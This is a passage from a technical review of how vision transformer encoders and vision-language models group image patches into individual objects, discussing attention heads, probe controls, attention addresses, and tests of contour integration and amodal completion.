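The search for continuity heads measured attention only between adjacent edge patches, so it doesn't show how an encoder would connect the nose and tail of a zebra seen side-on. One hypothesis is chaining, in which early heads link each edge patch to the next and later layers join these links into longer stretches, until patches at opposite ends of the animal share a mark. Tartaglini and Lepori did not test this. *How the visual brain can learn to parse images* describes a similar process in the visual cortex, where neurons increase their firing step by step as people or animals group the parts of an object. This gradual process occurs when two parts are connected only through other parts, as when someone traces a curve.

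In principle, a transformer has enough layers for chaining. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can determine which points in a network are connected, as long as no two connected points are more than $3^L$ steps apart.

The range triples with each layer because attention can use the information already stored at both patches. Suppose each patch stores a record of the patches up to $d$ steps away. Two patches up to $2d$ steps apart have overlapping records, so attention can match them. It then copies the second patch's record to the first, whose record now reaches up to $3d$ steps. Starting from immediate neighbours, three layers reach $3^3=27$ steps. This is enough to cover an outline around the border of a 14 by 14 grid, which would contain 52 patches, no two of them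 more than 26 steps apart along it.

Training may not produce this method even when the model has enough layers for it. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on random networks of 20 points. The models were almost perfect on new random networks, but almost never got every answer right on two separate chains of ten points, even though the longest path in those chains is nine steps, which two layers can handle. The models had learned a shortcut based on how many links each point has. When Ye and colleagues trained only on networks that the model had enough layers to solve, it learned the general method.

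Two separate chains resemble two outlines side by side, and photographs contain many cues, such as nearness and colour, that a model could use as shortcuts. The task is also harder for an image encoder, which must infer from pixels which patches are linked, whereas Ye and colleagues supplied the links as input.

Experiments on a complete vision-language model suggest that information travels along lines, but not very reliably. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) placed coloured dots along a line and trained probes on Qwen3-VL-8B to predict the colour of the next dot from the patch containing the current one. In the best encoder layer, probe accuracy was 57.0% when the line was alone, 48.4% with one other line nearby and 36.6% with two. The colour of the patch's own dot remained readable 100% of the time. The model's accuracy at tracing the whole line was 100%,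 98% and 28% in the same three conditions.

Nearness could account for some of the 57%, so the probe result is not clean evidence of chaining. But the decline suggests that any mechanism that follows edges may struggle with touching animals, because their outlines also run close together. Replacing the extra lines with other shapes had little effect on tracing. Hong and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on spirals, and it correctly traced 94.7% of those with widely spaced turns but only 20.3% of those with tightly packed ones. Letting the model reason first raised accuracy on the tight spirals by 55.5 points, though it often reconstructed the geometry instead of following the line.

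Attention can also connect distant patches directly, without a chain. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) made pairs of pictures by arranging the same 16 pieces in two ways, for example as a wolf and as an elephant. To recognise both, a model has to use the arrangement of the pieces. They then restricted attention in one block of DINOv2 at a time. Letting patches attend only to others within one or two steps badly disrupted recognition, especially in the middle blocks. Blocking attention to those nearby patches and leaving the distant ones made little or no difference.

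This favours direct long-range links for recognising whole shapes, but it doesn't rule out chaining. Links between neighbours could still form in the blocks that Doshi and colleagues left unchanged, and restricting attention to neighbours did less harm in early blocks, where most continuity heads are. Their experiments also measured recognition rather than binding. *Objects as Addresses* found that the heads that best separate individual objects in DINOv2 are much later in the network, so following outlines is probably only part of how the model binds patches.

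### Changing an outline in BEiT

In *Locating and Editing Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, Arnold and Gröbner (2026) studied figure-ground organisation, meaning which side of an outline is the object and which is the background. They used BEiT, a vision transformer trained to fill in masked patches by choosing from a fixed set of visual codes. They edited a single head and observed the effect on the model's output, which is more direct than relying on a probe.

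Researchers made 10,000 images of darts, four-sided shapes with a notch like the one at the back of an arrowhead, and masked the patches in the notch. BEiT usually filled in the notch, turning the dart into a triangle, instead of continuing the edges and leaving the notch open. This matches people's tendency to see convex regions as objects.

Arnold and Gröbner looked for the source of this preference by converting each head's output into scores for the visual codes, much as the logit lens does with words. They subtracted the score for codes that leave the notch open from the score for codes that fill it. The difference was slightly positive for head 9 in layer 0 and negative for head 6 in layer 9. The total stayed close to zero until the last layer, where it shifted towards filling the notch.

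When Arnold and Gröbner reduced the output of the layer-0 head to 0.3 of its normal strength, BEiT's predictions moved closer to the original dart than to the triangle, and its reconstructions kept the notch. A small early bias can therefore determine how the model completes a shape. However, the filled notch is black and the open one is white, so the head might be biased towards black patches rather than convex shapes. Repeating the edit with white darts on black would separate the two explanations. Arnold and Gröbner acknowledge that they tested only one model and only synthetic shapes.

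Other encoders also respond to these cues. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) tested 25 encoders with linear probes trained to separate object from background in photographs. The probes also worked on artificial images with random textures, where they strongly favoured surrounded regions as the object and, less strongly, convex ones. They usually worked best in middle layers, whereas BEiT's preference appeared only in its last layer. The two results are compatible because probes can detect information before the model has converted it into visual codes. Neither kind of test distinguishes individual objects from one another, since two touching zebras both count as figure against the same background.

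## How attention keeps two objects of the same kind apart

Continuity heads, which are mostly in early layers, link one piece of an outline to the next, but they alone cannot explain how an encoder keeps two whole animals apart. In *Objects as Addresses*, Sabri and colleagues searched eight encoders for attention heads that separate objects of the same kind, and found the best one in the second half of each network. In such a head, the patches of one zebra usually attend to one region of the picture, and those of another zebra to a different region.

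### A test that nearness and category cannot pass

Suppose a picture shows two zebras, A and B. Sabri and colleagues pair two patches of A, one three rows below and one column to the right of the other. They also pair a patch of A with a patch of B at the same offset. For every offset they use, they take as many same-object pairs as mixed pairs from each picture. All the patches lie on objects, and the two objects in a mixed pair always belong to the same category.

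Consider a rule that scores a pair using only its offset. Let $s^{+}$ be its score for a random same-animal pair and $s^{-}$ its score for a random mixed pair. The offsets of the two pairs follow the same distribution, so neither score is more likely to be the higher one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}=P(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac12\,P(s^{+}=s^{-})=\tfrac12$$

Category cannot help tell whether two patches belong to the same animal either, since both patches in every pair show a zebra. A pair's position in the frame could still help a little, because a pair that straddles the middle of a photograph may be more likely to span two animals. Sabri and colleagues checked this by replacing each patch's attention with that of the patch in the same position in another photograph. For DINOv2, the AUC fell from 0.870 to 0.523.

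They chose a layer and head for each encoder using 102 photographs from Pascal VOC, another collection with outlined objects. They then tested the same layers and heads on 101 other VOC photographs and 1,414 from COCO.

### What the control implies for earlier probe scores

Nearness alone reaches an AUC of 0.79 on same-category pairs without matched offsets. On such pairs, a probe could therefore score well above chance on two zebras without representing either animal. The 0.79 can't simply be subtracted from earlier scores, though, because those experiments used a different mix of pairs.

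Category is an even bigger problem for the ADE20K accuracies. When Sabri and colleagues reconstructed the procedure of Li, Salehi and colleagues, only 1.0% of the pairs came from two objects of the same category. A probe that wrongly joined every one of those pairs would lose only one percentage point of accuracy. DINOv2-Large could therefore score its 90.2% even if the probe could never tell two zebras apart. The same paper has better evidence on this question, from a few pictures of identical cars.

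On VOC photographs with pairs of this broad kind, a rule based only on whether two patches share a category scores 0.948. The broad test can also lead researchers to the wrong part of the network. In DINOv2, it favours the keys of a layer 11 head that respond to both buses in a picture of two. Another head, in layer 9, drops from 0.82 to 0.63 on same-category pairs after offset matching, so much of its apparent ability to separate objects came from how close together the patches were.

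### Individuals in the attention, categories in the values

Sabri and colleagues compared two patches without training a probe. They computed the cosine similarity of the patches' embeddings, and of their queries, keys and values within each head. They also used the query-key score and the attention weight between the patches, averaged over both directions. The table gives the AUC on matched pairs, with the best of the four query, key and attention measures in the "attention side" columns.

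| Encoder (Base size) | Embeddings, VOC | Attention side, VOC | Values, VOC | Embeddings, COCO | Attention side, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 0.593 | 0.644 | 0.598 | 0.586 | 0.623 |
| DINOv2 | 0.563 | 0.795 | 0.636 | 0.565 | 0.738 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 0.584 | 0.791 | 0.605 | 0.565 | 0.732 |
| DINOv3 | 0.605 | 0.810 | 0.596 | 0.602 | 0.765 |
| MAE | 0.621 | 0.812 | 0.700 | 0.610 | 0.765 |
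| CLIP | 0.627 | 0.779 | 0.648 | 0.611 | 0.746 |
| SigLIP | 0.550 | 0.737 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.702 |
| Supervised | 0.596 | 0.648 | 0.598 | 0.594 | 0.625 |

(Registers are extra vectors that a model processes alongside the patches and that have no place in the image.)

Embeddings score between 0.55 and 0.63, and the best of four attention measures scores between 0.62 and 0.81. Taking the best of four slightly inflates the attention score, but each of the four beats both embeddings and values in every row. Choosing the best head doesn't explain the advantage either, because the researchers did the same for values.

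The CLIP and SigLIP rows matter most for vision-language models, since these are the two encoders trained on captions. CLIP's attention reaches 0.779 on VOC and 0.746 on COCO, not far behind DINOv3, and SigLIP's reaches 0.737 and 0.702. CLIP's scores here are better evidence that it separates individuals than its ADE20K accuracy was. However, the CLIP tested here is a Base model, while LLaVA-1.5 uses a Large one at a higher resolution.

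Despite their low scores, the embeddings must contain any information about individual objects that query-key scores reveal, because each head computes its queries and keys from the embeddings. A quadratic probe could extract this information. Cosine similarity misses it because it weights every dimension equally, and most dimensions presumably encode other things.

*CoViT* (2026) addresses the same weakness of plain similarity. It describes vision transformers as inherently unable to distinguish individuals of one category, because two dogs in a picture get roughly the same embeddings, and it adds training to push those embeddings apart. The embedding columns of the table support this observation, but "inherently" is too strong, because attention heads in encoders without the added training can separate objects of the same kind.

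At the heads chosen for separating individuals, Sabri and colleagues ran two more tests with matched offsets, one on telling objects from background and one on telling categories apart. The attention side was best at separating individuals and the values were best at separating categories, although only 47 photographs were suitable for the category test. The two were about equal at telling objects from background. This fits with *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, 2026), which reports object information in queries, keys and values alike. The maps in that paper mainly separate foreground from background, which does not require telling one zebra from another.

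Such a head could attend to zebra A in particular but copy mostly the information "zebra". This may partly explain why token maps and final-layer embeddings contain much more information about an object's category than about which individual object it is.

### Attention addresses

To see where a patch reads, Sabri and colleagues reduce its attention to a single point. Let $A_{ij}$ be the attention of patch $i$ to patch $j$, and let $p_j$ be the row and column of patch $j$. Some attention goes to the class token or to registers, which have no position, so they first rescale the rest to add up to one. The attention address of patch $i$ is then the average position it reads from:

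$$\mu_i=\sum_j \tilde A_{ij}\,p_j,\qquad \tilde A_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{ik}}$$

where both sums run over image patches only.

For example, in a grid with two rows and four columns, both numbered from zero, zebra A might cover columns 0 and 1 and zebra B columns 2 and 3. Three patches in the top row might each give 20% of their attention to the class token and divide the other 80% as follows.

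| Patch | Attention to other patches | After rescaling | Address (row, column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), on A | 40% to (0, 1), 40% to (1, 1) | 0.5, 0.5 | (0.5, 1.0) |
| (0, 1), on A | 20% to (0, 0), 20% to (0, 1), 40% to (1, 1) | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (0.5, 0.75) |
| (0, 2), on B | 40% to (0, 3), 20% to (1, 2), 20% to (1, 3) | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | (0.5, 2.75) |

For the second patch, the column is $0.25\times0+0.25\times1+0.5\times1=0.75$. The middle patch is one column away from each of the others, so comparing positions cannot distinguish the two pairs. Comparing addresses can, because the middle patch's address is only 0.25 from that of the other A patch but 2 from that of the B patch.

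A patch's address is an average of the positions it attends to, so the patch may not attend to the address itself. For example, a patch that attends only to the two ends of a zebra, and equally to each, has an address in the middle.

In DINOv2's selected head (layer 10 of 12), addresses separate individuals on VOC with an AUC of 0.870, compared with 0.795 for the attention between the two patches. Two patches of one zebra therefore don't need to attend to each other much, as long as their attention goes to the same place. Comparing the patches' entire attention patterns gives 0.873, so the address's two coordinates keep nearly all of the useful information. When the researchers replaced the real attention with a pattern that depended only on distance and had the same average reach, the AUC was 0.518, so a simple preference for nearby patches doesn't explain the result.

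Sabri and colleagues then tested whether the address depends on appearance. They used 215 COCO photographs of several people, with marked body parts. A same-person pair joined different parts of one person, such as a head and a torso, and a mixed pair joined the same two parts from different people at the same offset. In DINOv2, addresses reached 0.935, compared with 0.856 for queries, 0.720 for values and 0.651 for embeddings. A head looks more like another head than like a torso, so appearance would be of little use in this test.

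Another test used pixel-identical copies of a zebra pasted onto natural backgrounds, with three zebras and three backgrounds. In all nine combinations, the two copies had separate addresses in both DINOv2 and DINOv3. When one copy moved, its address shifted by an average of 4.68 patches in DINOv2 and 4.61 in DINOv3, while the stationary copy's address shifted by 0.98 and 1.22.

Nine scenes is a small sample, but they support the earlier point that a late head can keep copies apart even where a probe's scores merge them. They also suggest that the head separates identical copies by location, since that is the only way the copies differ. Location is often enough to tell two zebras apart in one photograph, but it would not identify the same zebra in another.

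### How a query selects a region

The address describes where a patch reads from but doesn't explain why a nose and a tail read from the same place. Sabri and colleagues looked for the cause in the keys. If part of every key records the position of its patch, a query can select a region by weighting that part.

They averaged the keys at each grid position of DINOv2's selected head over the 102 development photographs, which blurs out most of the content. They then fitted the average key $\bar k$ as a quadratic function of row $r$ and column $c$, both centred and scaled:

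$$\bar k(r,c)\approx b_0+r\,b_r+c\,b_c+r^2b_{rr}+c^2b_{cc}+rc\,b_{rc}$$

Each $b$ is a vector of 64 numbers. The fit captures 91% of the variation in the average keys, compared with 67% for a linear fit, and it uses no object labels.

The dot product of patch $i$'s query with the last five vectors gives five numbers, which Sabri and colleagues call its spatial request. (The term $q_i\cdot b_0$ is the same for every destination and cancels in the softmax.) The five numbers define a smooth map of scores over the picture:

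$$F_i(r,c)=\alpha r+\beta c+\gamma r^2+\delta c^2+\epsilon rc$$

Suppose one query gives $\beta=2$, $\gamma=\delta=-1$ and zero for the rest. Then

$$F=2c-c^2-r^2=1-(c-1)^2-r^2$$

The map peaks at $r=0$, $c=1$, which is halfway down the picture and about four columns right of centre on the 14 by 14 grid. Changing $\beta$ to −2 moves the peak to the same distance left of centre. Changing this one number could therefore give two zebras standing side by side different reading places. Without the squared terms, the map would be a tilted plane, and its highest point would always be at the edge of the picture.

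Applying the softmax to this map and averaging the positions gives a requested destination, which is where the patch would read if keys contained only position. Across the patches of the 215 photographs of people, the requested destination explains 62% of the variation in the real addresses. Much of the rest comes from the image-specific content of the keys, which the fit leaves out.

The request separates individuals about as well as the address does, scoring 0.872 on VOC. It scores only 0.517 in an untrained network, so the separation comes from training. At the selected heads of CLIP and SigLIP, requests score 0.769 and 0.720 on COCO, slightly better than the best attention-side scores in the table. CLIP's requested destinations explain 57% of the variation in its addresses, while SigLIP's explain none, apparently because about a third of each patch's attention at that head goes to a single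 patch. SigLIP's figure rises to 60% when the two most-attended patches of each image are left out.

This depends on late layers keeping some record of position, but Li, Salehi and colleagues thought that DINOv2's late layers discard it. Both results would fit if those layers lose only the finer detail about position. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) traced position information through a DINO-family encoder and found that a detailed code in the early layers shrinks to roughly two dimensions in the last ones. Such a code may be too coarse to identify an exact patch but good enough to indicate a region. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), position becomes easier to read with depth in DINOv3 and harder in DINOv2, yet both have strong heads for individuals in layer 10.

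This account explains how a query leads to a region, but not what must have given the nose and tail of one zebra similar queries earlier in the network. In a picture of two cows, Sabri and colleagues found that the animals' queries pointed to the border in layers 2 to 4 and were distinct from each other from layer 6 onward. Early-layer heads that follow outlines could be what makes queries from the same animal similar, but nobody has tested this.

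### Giving one patch another person's request

The request could still be a by-product of how the head chooses where to read. To find out, Sabri and colleagues edited it. In each of the 215 photographs, they took a patch on person A and a patch on person B, and gave the first patch the second one's request. If $M$ is the matrix whose rows are the five position vectors, the request is $\theta=Mq$, and the smallest change to the query that does this is

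$$\Delta q=M^{+}(\theta_B-\theta_A)$$

where $M^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $M$. As a control, they changed the query by the same amount in random directions that leave the request as it was. They edited one query at one head and let the rest of DINOv2 run normally.

The table shows the patch's attention to person B minus its attention to person A. A value of −1 would mean the patch attends only to A, and +1 only to B.

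| Head | Before | With B's request | With a random change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 (edited) | −0.504 | +0.222 | −0.493 |
| Layer 11 | −0.361 | −0.251 | −0.360 |
| Layer 12 | −0.280 | −0.242 | −0.280 |

At the edited head, the patch switched from reading mostly A to reading mostly B. The address moved 3.68 patches on average, compared with 0.40 in the control. The predicted shifts explain 82% of the variation in the actual shifts, without any fitting between the two. The effect grew smoothly with the size of the edit, and a request from a different patch of person A left the attention on A. These results are good evidence that the request controls where this head reads.

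The edit is large, though, averaging 60% of the query's length, and it can also change how the query interacts with the content of the keys. Sabri and colleagues therefore claim that this component of the query exerts control, but they don't claim that the quadratic map is the only cause.

The same swap reversed the preference in six of the other seven Base encoders. CLIP's preference went from −0.54 to +0.31, and the predictions explained 71% of the variation in its shifts. SigLIP's went from −0.20 to +0.13, but the predictions were worse than guessing the average shift. In the supervised encoder, the selected head kept its preference for A.

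The bottom rows of the table show that later heads sensitive to individuals shifted slightly towards B but still attended more to A. The edit therefore redirects one head without changing which person the rest of the network assigns the patch to. This is unsurprising, since the other 11 heads in the layer, and every other patch, still have their original queries. Reassigning a patch to another person would probably require changing several heads at once, and perhaps earlier layers too. The experiment also measured only attention, so it doesn't show whether an answer or a caption would change.

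### Grouping whole pictures

If patches of one object have similar requests, clustering the requests should divide a picture into individual objects. Sabri and colleagues clustered the requests with mean-shift, an algorithm that finds the number of clusters itself, on 1,587 COCO photographs that each contain at least two objects of the same category. They scored the clusters with the adjusted Rand index, which measures agreement with the true grouping over all pairs of patches. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping.

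| What the algorithm clusters (DINOv2) | Score on object patches |
|---|---|
| Full attention patterns | 0.649 |
| Spatial requests | 0.615 |
| Final features with patch coordinates added | 0.403 |
| Patch coordinates alone | 0.325 |
| Final features | 0.289 |

Requests did better than final features in 84% of the photographs. Position alone, shown in the coordinate rows, reaches little more than half the requests' score. This suggests that requests, although they are about position, don't group patches simply by where they are.

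With CLIP, requests score 0.511 and final features score 0.209. The corresponding scores with SigLIP are 0.445 and 0.154. A vision-language model usually passes only embeddings to its connector, not queries and keys, so the language model doesn't receive this grouping in its most readable form. It would have to recover the grouping with its own attention.

The score counts only patches that annotators had assigned to objects, so it doesn't penalize the algorithm for breaking the background into many groups or for letting some object groups spill into it. SPOT, a model trained to divide pictures into objects, generally produced better outlines on COCO photographs, but requests were better at separating individuals. Requests can therefore be used to see which zebra a patch belongs to, but finding where the zebras end requires another method. Sabri and colleagues also caution that the head does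 not separate every pair of touching objects.

### The dispute over MAE

MAE has the highest attention-side score on VOC and ties with DINOv3 for the highest on COCO, but it came last in the probe experiments. It scored less than four points above always answering "different" in the experiment by Li, Salehi and colleagues, and had an AUC of 0.54 in Singal's.

One difference is that the probes use embeddings, while Sabri and colleagues use attention. The choice matters for MAE, where clustering the requests gives 0.617, the best result of the eight encoders, but clustering the final features gives 0.177, the second worst. A plausible reason, suggested in *Which Direction to Choose?* (2025), is that MAE's last layers feed a decoder that has to rebuild pixels, so their features may capture more texture and less meaning.

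But this can't be the whole explanation, because a quadratic probe could in principle copy the query and key matrices of MAE's best head and do about as well as that head's query-key score. Tartaglini and Lepori got 99.0% from a quadratic probe on MAE's embeddings with two identical blobs, so some probes can evidently read the information from the embeddings.

The mix of pairs is a better candidate explanation. Broad tests mostly measure how well an encoder separates categories, and *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) found that MAE clusters patches by texture and colour. An encoder like that would do badly on ADE20K pairs but would have no disadvantage on matched pairs, where category doesn't help. However, MAE does capture some category information. *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders* (2026) reports that even its individual patches separate by image class.

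The mix of pairs also doesn't explain a score as low as 0.54. A probe should score well above that on unmatched pairs using nearness alone, and position is easy to find in MAE, where *What DINO saw* found channels whose values rise steadily across the image. A probe that doesn't detect even nearness has probably failed to use what the embeddings contain. Singal tried only one layer, which may have been a poor one. Li, Salehi and colleagues tried every layer, so the choice of layer can't explain their result.

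Picking the best of 144 heads probably didn't inflate MAE's score, because Sabri and colleagues tested on photographs they hadn't used for the selection and treated every encoder alike. But a high score shows only that at least one head separates individuals well, and the rest of the network may do so poorly. Rawlekar and colleagues' examples give some reason to think that MAE's attention is uneven, since its maps were noisier than DINO's and included more background.

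Differences in set-up remain a possible explanation. Both weak results come from MAE-Large, while Sabri and colleagues and Tartaglini and Lepori used MAE-Base. For encoders other than DINOv2, Li, Salehi and colleagues also enlarged the photographs and cut them into pieces that fit each encoder's input. Patches in different pieces cannot exchange information, although CLIP and the supervised encoder still performed adequately under the same conditions. The object labels may also have been matched to the wrong patches, though this is only a guess. MAE's training procedure shuffles the patches before hiding most of them, and the mismatch would occur if any shuffling carried over into the probe runs.

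MAE probably separates individuals, and the two low scores probably reflect how the researchers ran the probes. Training the quadratic probe on matched pairs from both sizes of MAE, starting from the best head's own query and key matrices, would largely settle the question. If MAE's high scores are confirmed, they give modest support to the opening section's guess that filling in missing patches teaches a model more about individuals than matching captions does. MAE leads CLIP by only 0.03 on VOC and 0.02 on COCO.

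## Broken outlines and partly hidden objects

When a tree trunk hides the middle of a zebra, no visible outline connects the head to the rump, and the two fragments may look different. People still represent the hidden middle, a process called amodal completion. Through closure, they also see a whole in a broken outline, such as a dashed circle, where the gaps are empty rather than covered by another object.

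Peters and Kriegeskorte describe how people tend to complete a partly hidden object by extending its visible edges smoothly behind the obstacle or by favouring a symmetrical shape. Such cues can override what a person knows about the object. If a box covers part of a row of horses, people may see one implausibly long horse. According to *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* (2024), researchers have recorded activity for completed parts in the primary visual cortex of monkeys, an early stage of visual processing.

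### A square with a bite taken out

*MindSet* (Biscione, Montero and colleagues, 2026) describes a search experiment by Rensink and Enns (1998) that shows amodal completion. People looked for a notched black square among complete black squares and white discs. They found it quickly when it stood alone, but took longer when a white disc sat exactly in the notch and seemed to cover part of the square. The visible part of the square was the same in both cases. With the disc in place, people treated the square as whole, which made it hard to pick out from the complete squares. They did so even though it slowed them down, which suggests that completion is automatic.

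Biscione and colleagues ran a version of this test on 15 neural networks trained to classify images. They compared each network's activations for a complete shape, a notched shape, and the complete shape partly covered. If a network completes hidden parts, its activations for the covered shape should be closer to those for the complete shape than its activations for the notched shape are. Most networks showed this pattern at the layer where the difference was largest. But across all layers, the effect was minimal and inconsistent. In one network it appeared early and then vanished, and in another it persisted but stayed small. The researchers warn that picking the layer with the largest effect is uninformative.

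The experiment isolates completion well because it presents the same visible shape with and without the occluder. But the notched square is in one piece, so a network could complete it without linking any fragments. Conversely, an encoder could link a zebra's head and rump as one animal without representing the stripes behind the trunk.

### Accurate answers and human-like errors on silhouettes

In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 15 encoders and 30 models that answer in text (seven open and 23 closed). To test closure, they used 80 filled black silhouettes and asked which of 16 categories each showed. Ten people had already answered the same question in an earlier study. The encoders produce no text, so the researchers assigned each silhouette to the category whose average embedding was most similar to its own.

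Besides accuracy, they measured error consistency, which indicates whether a model fails on the same pictures as people do:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the fraction of pictures that the model and a person both get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the fraction expected if their errors were unrelated. A score of 0 means they agree no more than their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. Pairs of people averaged 0.489.

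| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| MAE | 38.8% | 0.188 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.453 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0% | 0.441 |
| SigLIP | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82.3% | 0.391 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 85.1% | 0.493 |

SigLIP is more accurate than CLIP, but its errors are less like people's. These figures imply that SigLIP's results match a person's on about 78% of the silhouettes and CLIP's on about 79%. The agreement expected by chance is 65% for SigLIP but only 61% for CLIP, because a more accurate model agrees with people more often just by being right.

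Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched the consistency between people. The paper's title slightly overstates this contrast. Across all the models, the rankings by accuracy and by error consistency have a weak positive correlation (0.38), so more accurate models tend to be slightly more human-like. The relationship reverses among the open models that answer in text, where every model more accurate than people had a lower consistency than LLaVA-1.5. Small differences mean little because there were only 80 pictures. CLIP's accuracy, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of about 66% to 84%.

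Athreya and Malladi treat silhouettes as a test of closure because the model has to recognise an object from its shape alone. But a filled silhouette is a single connected region with a complete outline, so the model has no fragments to link. It might even ignore most of the outline, since a trunk is enough to identify an elephant.

Baker and Elder (2022), whose experiment Biscione and colleagues include in their collection, cut silhouettes in half, flipped the top half left to right and rejoined it to the bottom. This keeps most of the local features but distorts the overall shape. People became much worse at naming the objects, while neural networks did about as well as before. A network could therefore score highly on silhouettes by recognising a category from one or two distinctive pieces.

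In the similarity tests, models had to pick the odd one out of three colours or three objects. None of the seven open models that answer in text beat the 39% they would have scored on objects by always choosing the same position, and only three beat the equivalent 35% for colours. CLIP scored 49.8% on objects and 50.8% on colours. Athreya and Malladi conclude that the answers reflect little of the organisation in the encoders. However, the tasks were not equally hard, because the encoders received each item as a separate image while the answering models had to read a numbered row of three. Neither test measures whether a model can tell which patches belong to one object.

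### Outlines made of dots and dashes

In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) took pictures of everyday objects without backgrounds and replaced each outline with separate fragments. They then removed some of the fragments, leaving as few as 12%. Fifty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category from 12 options, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

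The researchers also tested 1,038 vision models. They trained a simple classifier on each model's features, using 120 other broken outlines at each level of fragmentation. They also tested 621 of the models without this classifier, since those models already had suitable category labels. The table gives accuracies taken from the curves they fitted to the results.

| Fragments shown | People | Models with a trained classifier | Models used as they were |
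|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

With very few fragments, the models with a trained classifier did as well as people. As more fragments appeared, people improved much faster than the models, as we would expect if people combine fragments and most models mainly collect separate clues. These results are averages, though, and individual models varied a lot. Models trained on more images did considerably better (the correlation was 0.81), and GPT-4o, which answered without extra training, came close to human accuracy.

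To test more directly for linking, Lonnqvist and colleagues made each outline from either dots or short line segments. A dot marks only a point on the outline, while a segment also shows the outline's direction there. Both people and models did better with segments than with dots, and models trained on more images tended to show a larger difference. The researchers take this as evidence that models learn contour integration from data.

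The comparison is useful but doesn't fully separate linking segments from using local clues. Even by itself, a segment contains more information than a dot. A picture of a bottle has many vertical segments and one of a wheel has segments at every angle, so a model could benefit from the mixture of directions without relating any segment to its neighbours. A stricter control would leave each segment in place but turn it by a random angle, so that the pieces no longer line up. Each picture also contains only one object, so a model never has to decide which of two objects a fragment belongs to.

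### What MAE fills in

MAE is trained to produce pixels for masked regions, so researchers can see how it completes a shape. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) used this to test whether distant fragments affect what the model puts in a gap. They drew a contour from separate segments and masked one of them. They left its two neighbours unchanged and rotated five distant segments in place by up to 90 degrees. In the published examples, MAE filled in the clearest segment when all the segments lined up, and several of the rotated versions gave fainter or more diffuse results.

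This comes close to the control that the silhouette test lacks. The fragments next to the gap are identical in every version, and a broken line has no category to recognise, so neither the nearby fragments nor category recognition can explain the change. The researchers did not report numbers for the rotations, but in a related experiment with 40 displays, the average squared error in the masked patch was 0.056 when the contour was aligned and 0.082 when it was disrupted.

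Li, Lin and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible. MAE's encoder processes the visible patches, and its decoder produces the missing pixels. Removing the 32 most important of the 128 decoder heads raised the error on aligned contours to 0.081, almost as high as for disrupted ones. They acknowledge that removing heads may impair reconstruction in general, so this doesn't show that those heads specialise in contours.

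The training images affect how MAE completes a shape. The researchers continued training one copy of the model on 100,000 photographs and another on texforms, which are altered versions of the photographs that keep textures and some coarse shape but break up the objects. They then masked one arm of a cross. A model could continue the nearby edge in a straight line, leaving three arms, or restore the fourth arm to make the cross symmetrical. The table gives the average squared difference between the model's output and each of these completions, so a lower value means a closer match.

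| Training | Straight edge | Fourth arm |
|---|---|---|
| Original MAE | 0.225 | 0.050 |
| More photographs | 0.269 | 0.073 |
| Texforms | 0.007 | 0.247 |

The original model and the one trained on more photographs usually restored the arm, while the texform model almost always drew the straight edge. Training on images of whole objects therefore seems to keep MAE using global shape. This preference isn't universal, since on a circle with lobes the model trained on more photographs was about equally close to both solutions.

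Vision-language models that use MAE as an encoder normally discard its decoder, so it matters more whether the encoder has already linked the fragments. When the researchers combined the photograph-trained encoder with the texform-trained decoder, the preference for the fourth arm disappeared. The opposite combination also favoured the straight edge. Both parts appear to matter, although a mismatch between them could also have caused the change.

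Masking a region also differs from hiding it behind another object. MAE's encoder receives no patch for a masked region, and training rewards the decoder for reproducing what the original picture showed there. If a tree trunk covered part of a zebra in that region, the decoder is trained to reproduce the bark. The objective doesn't directly reward representing the hidden part of the zebra, so success at filling masked gaps is better evidence of closure than of amodal completion.

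### Illusory triangles and scrambled pictures

In *From Local Cues to Global Percepts*, an earlier study, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of closure inside MAE. They used the Kanizsa triangle, in which three black discs with wedges cut out make people see a white triangle that isn't drawn. They reduced the activations of selected attention heads to three dimensions and displayed them as colours. The triangle stood out from the background when the wedges lined up, but not when the discs were misaligned.

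The misaligned discs are a good control because a single disc gives no hint of a triangle in either arrangement. However, the evidence is only a few pictures from selected heads, with no measure of how often the effect occurs. It also concerns separating a figure from its background, and the researchers did not test whether the three discs' patches share a mark.

In a larger, quantitative test from the same study, the researchers generated two scrambled versions of a photograph that kept its local textures but destroyed its layout, then asked which of the three images was the odd one out. A model's answer was the image whose final features differed most from those of the other two. MAE and CLIP did best, and some models beat the 32 people who took the test. DINOv2 did significantly worse than MAE and CLIP, and most models trained only to classify images did worse than people.

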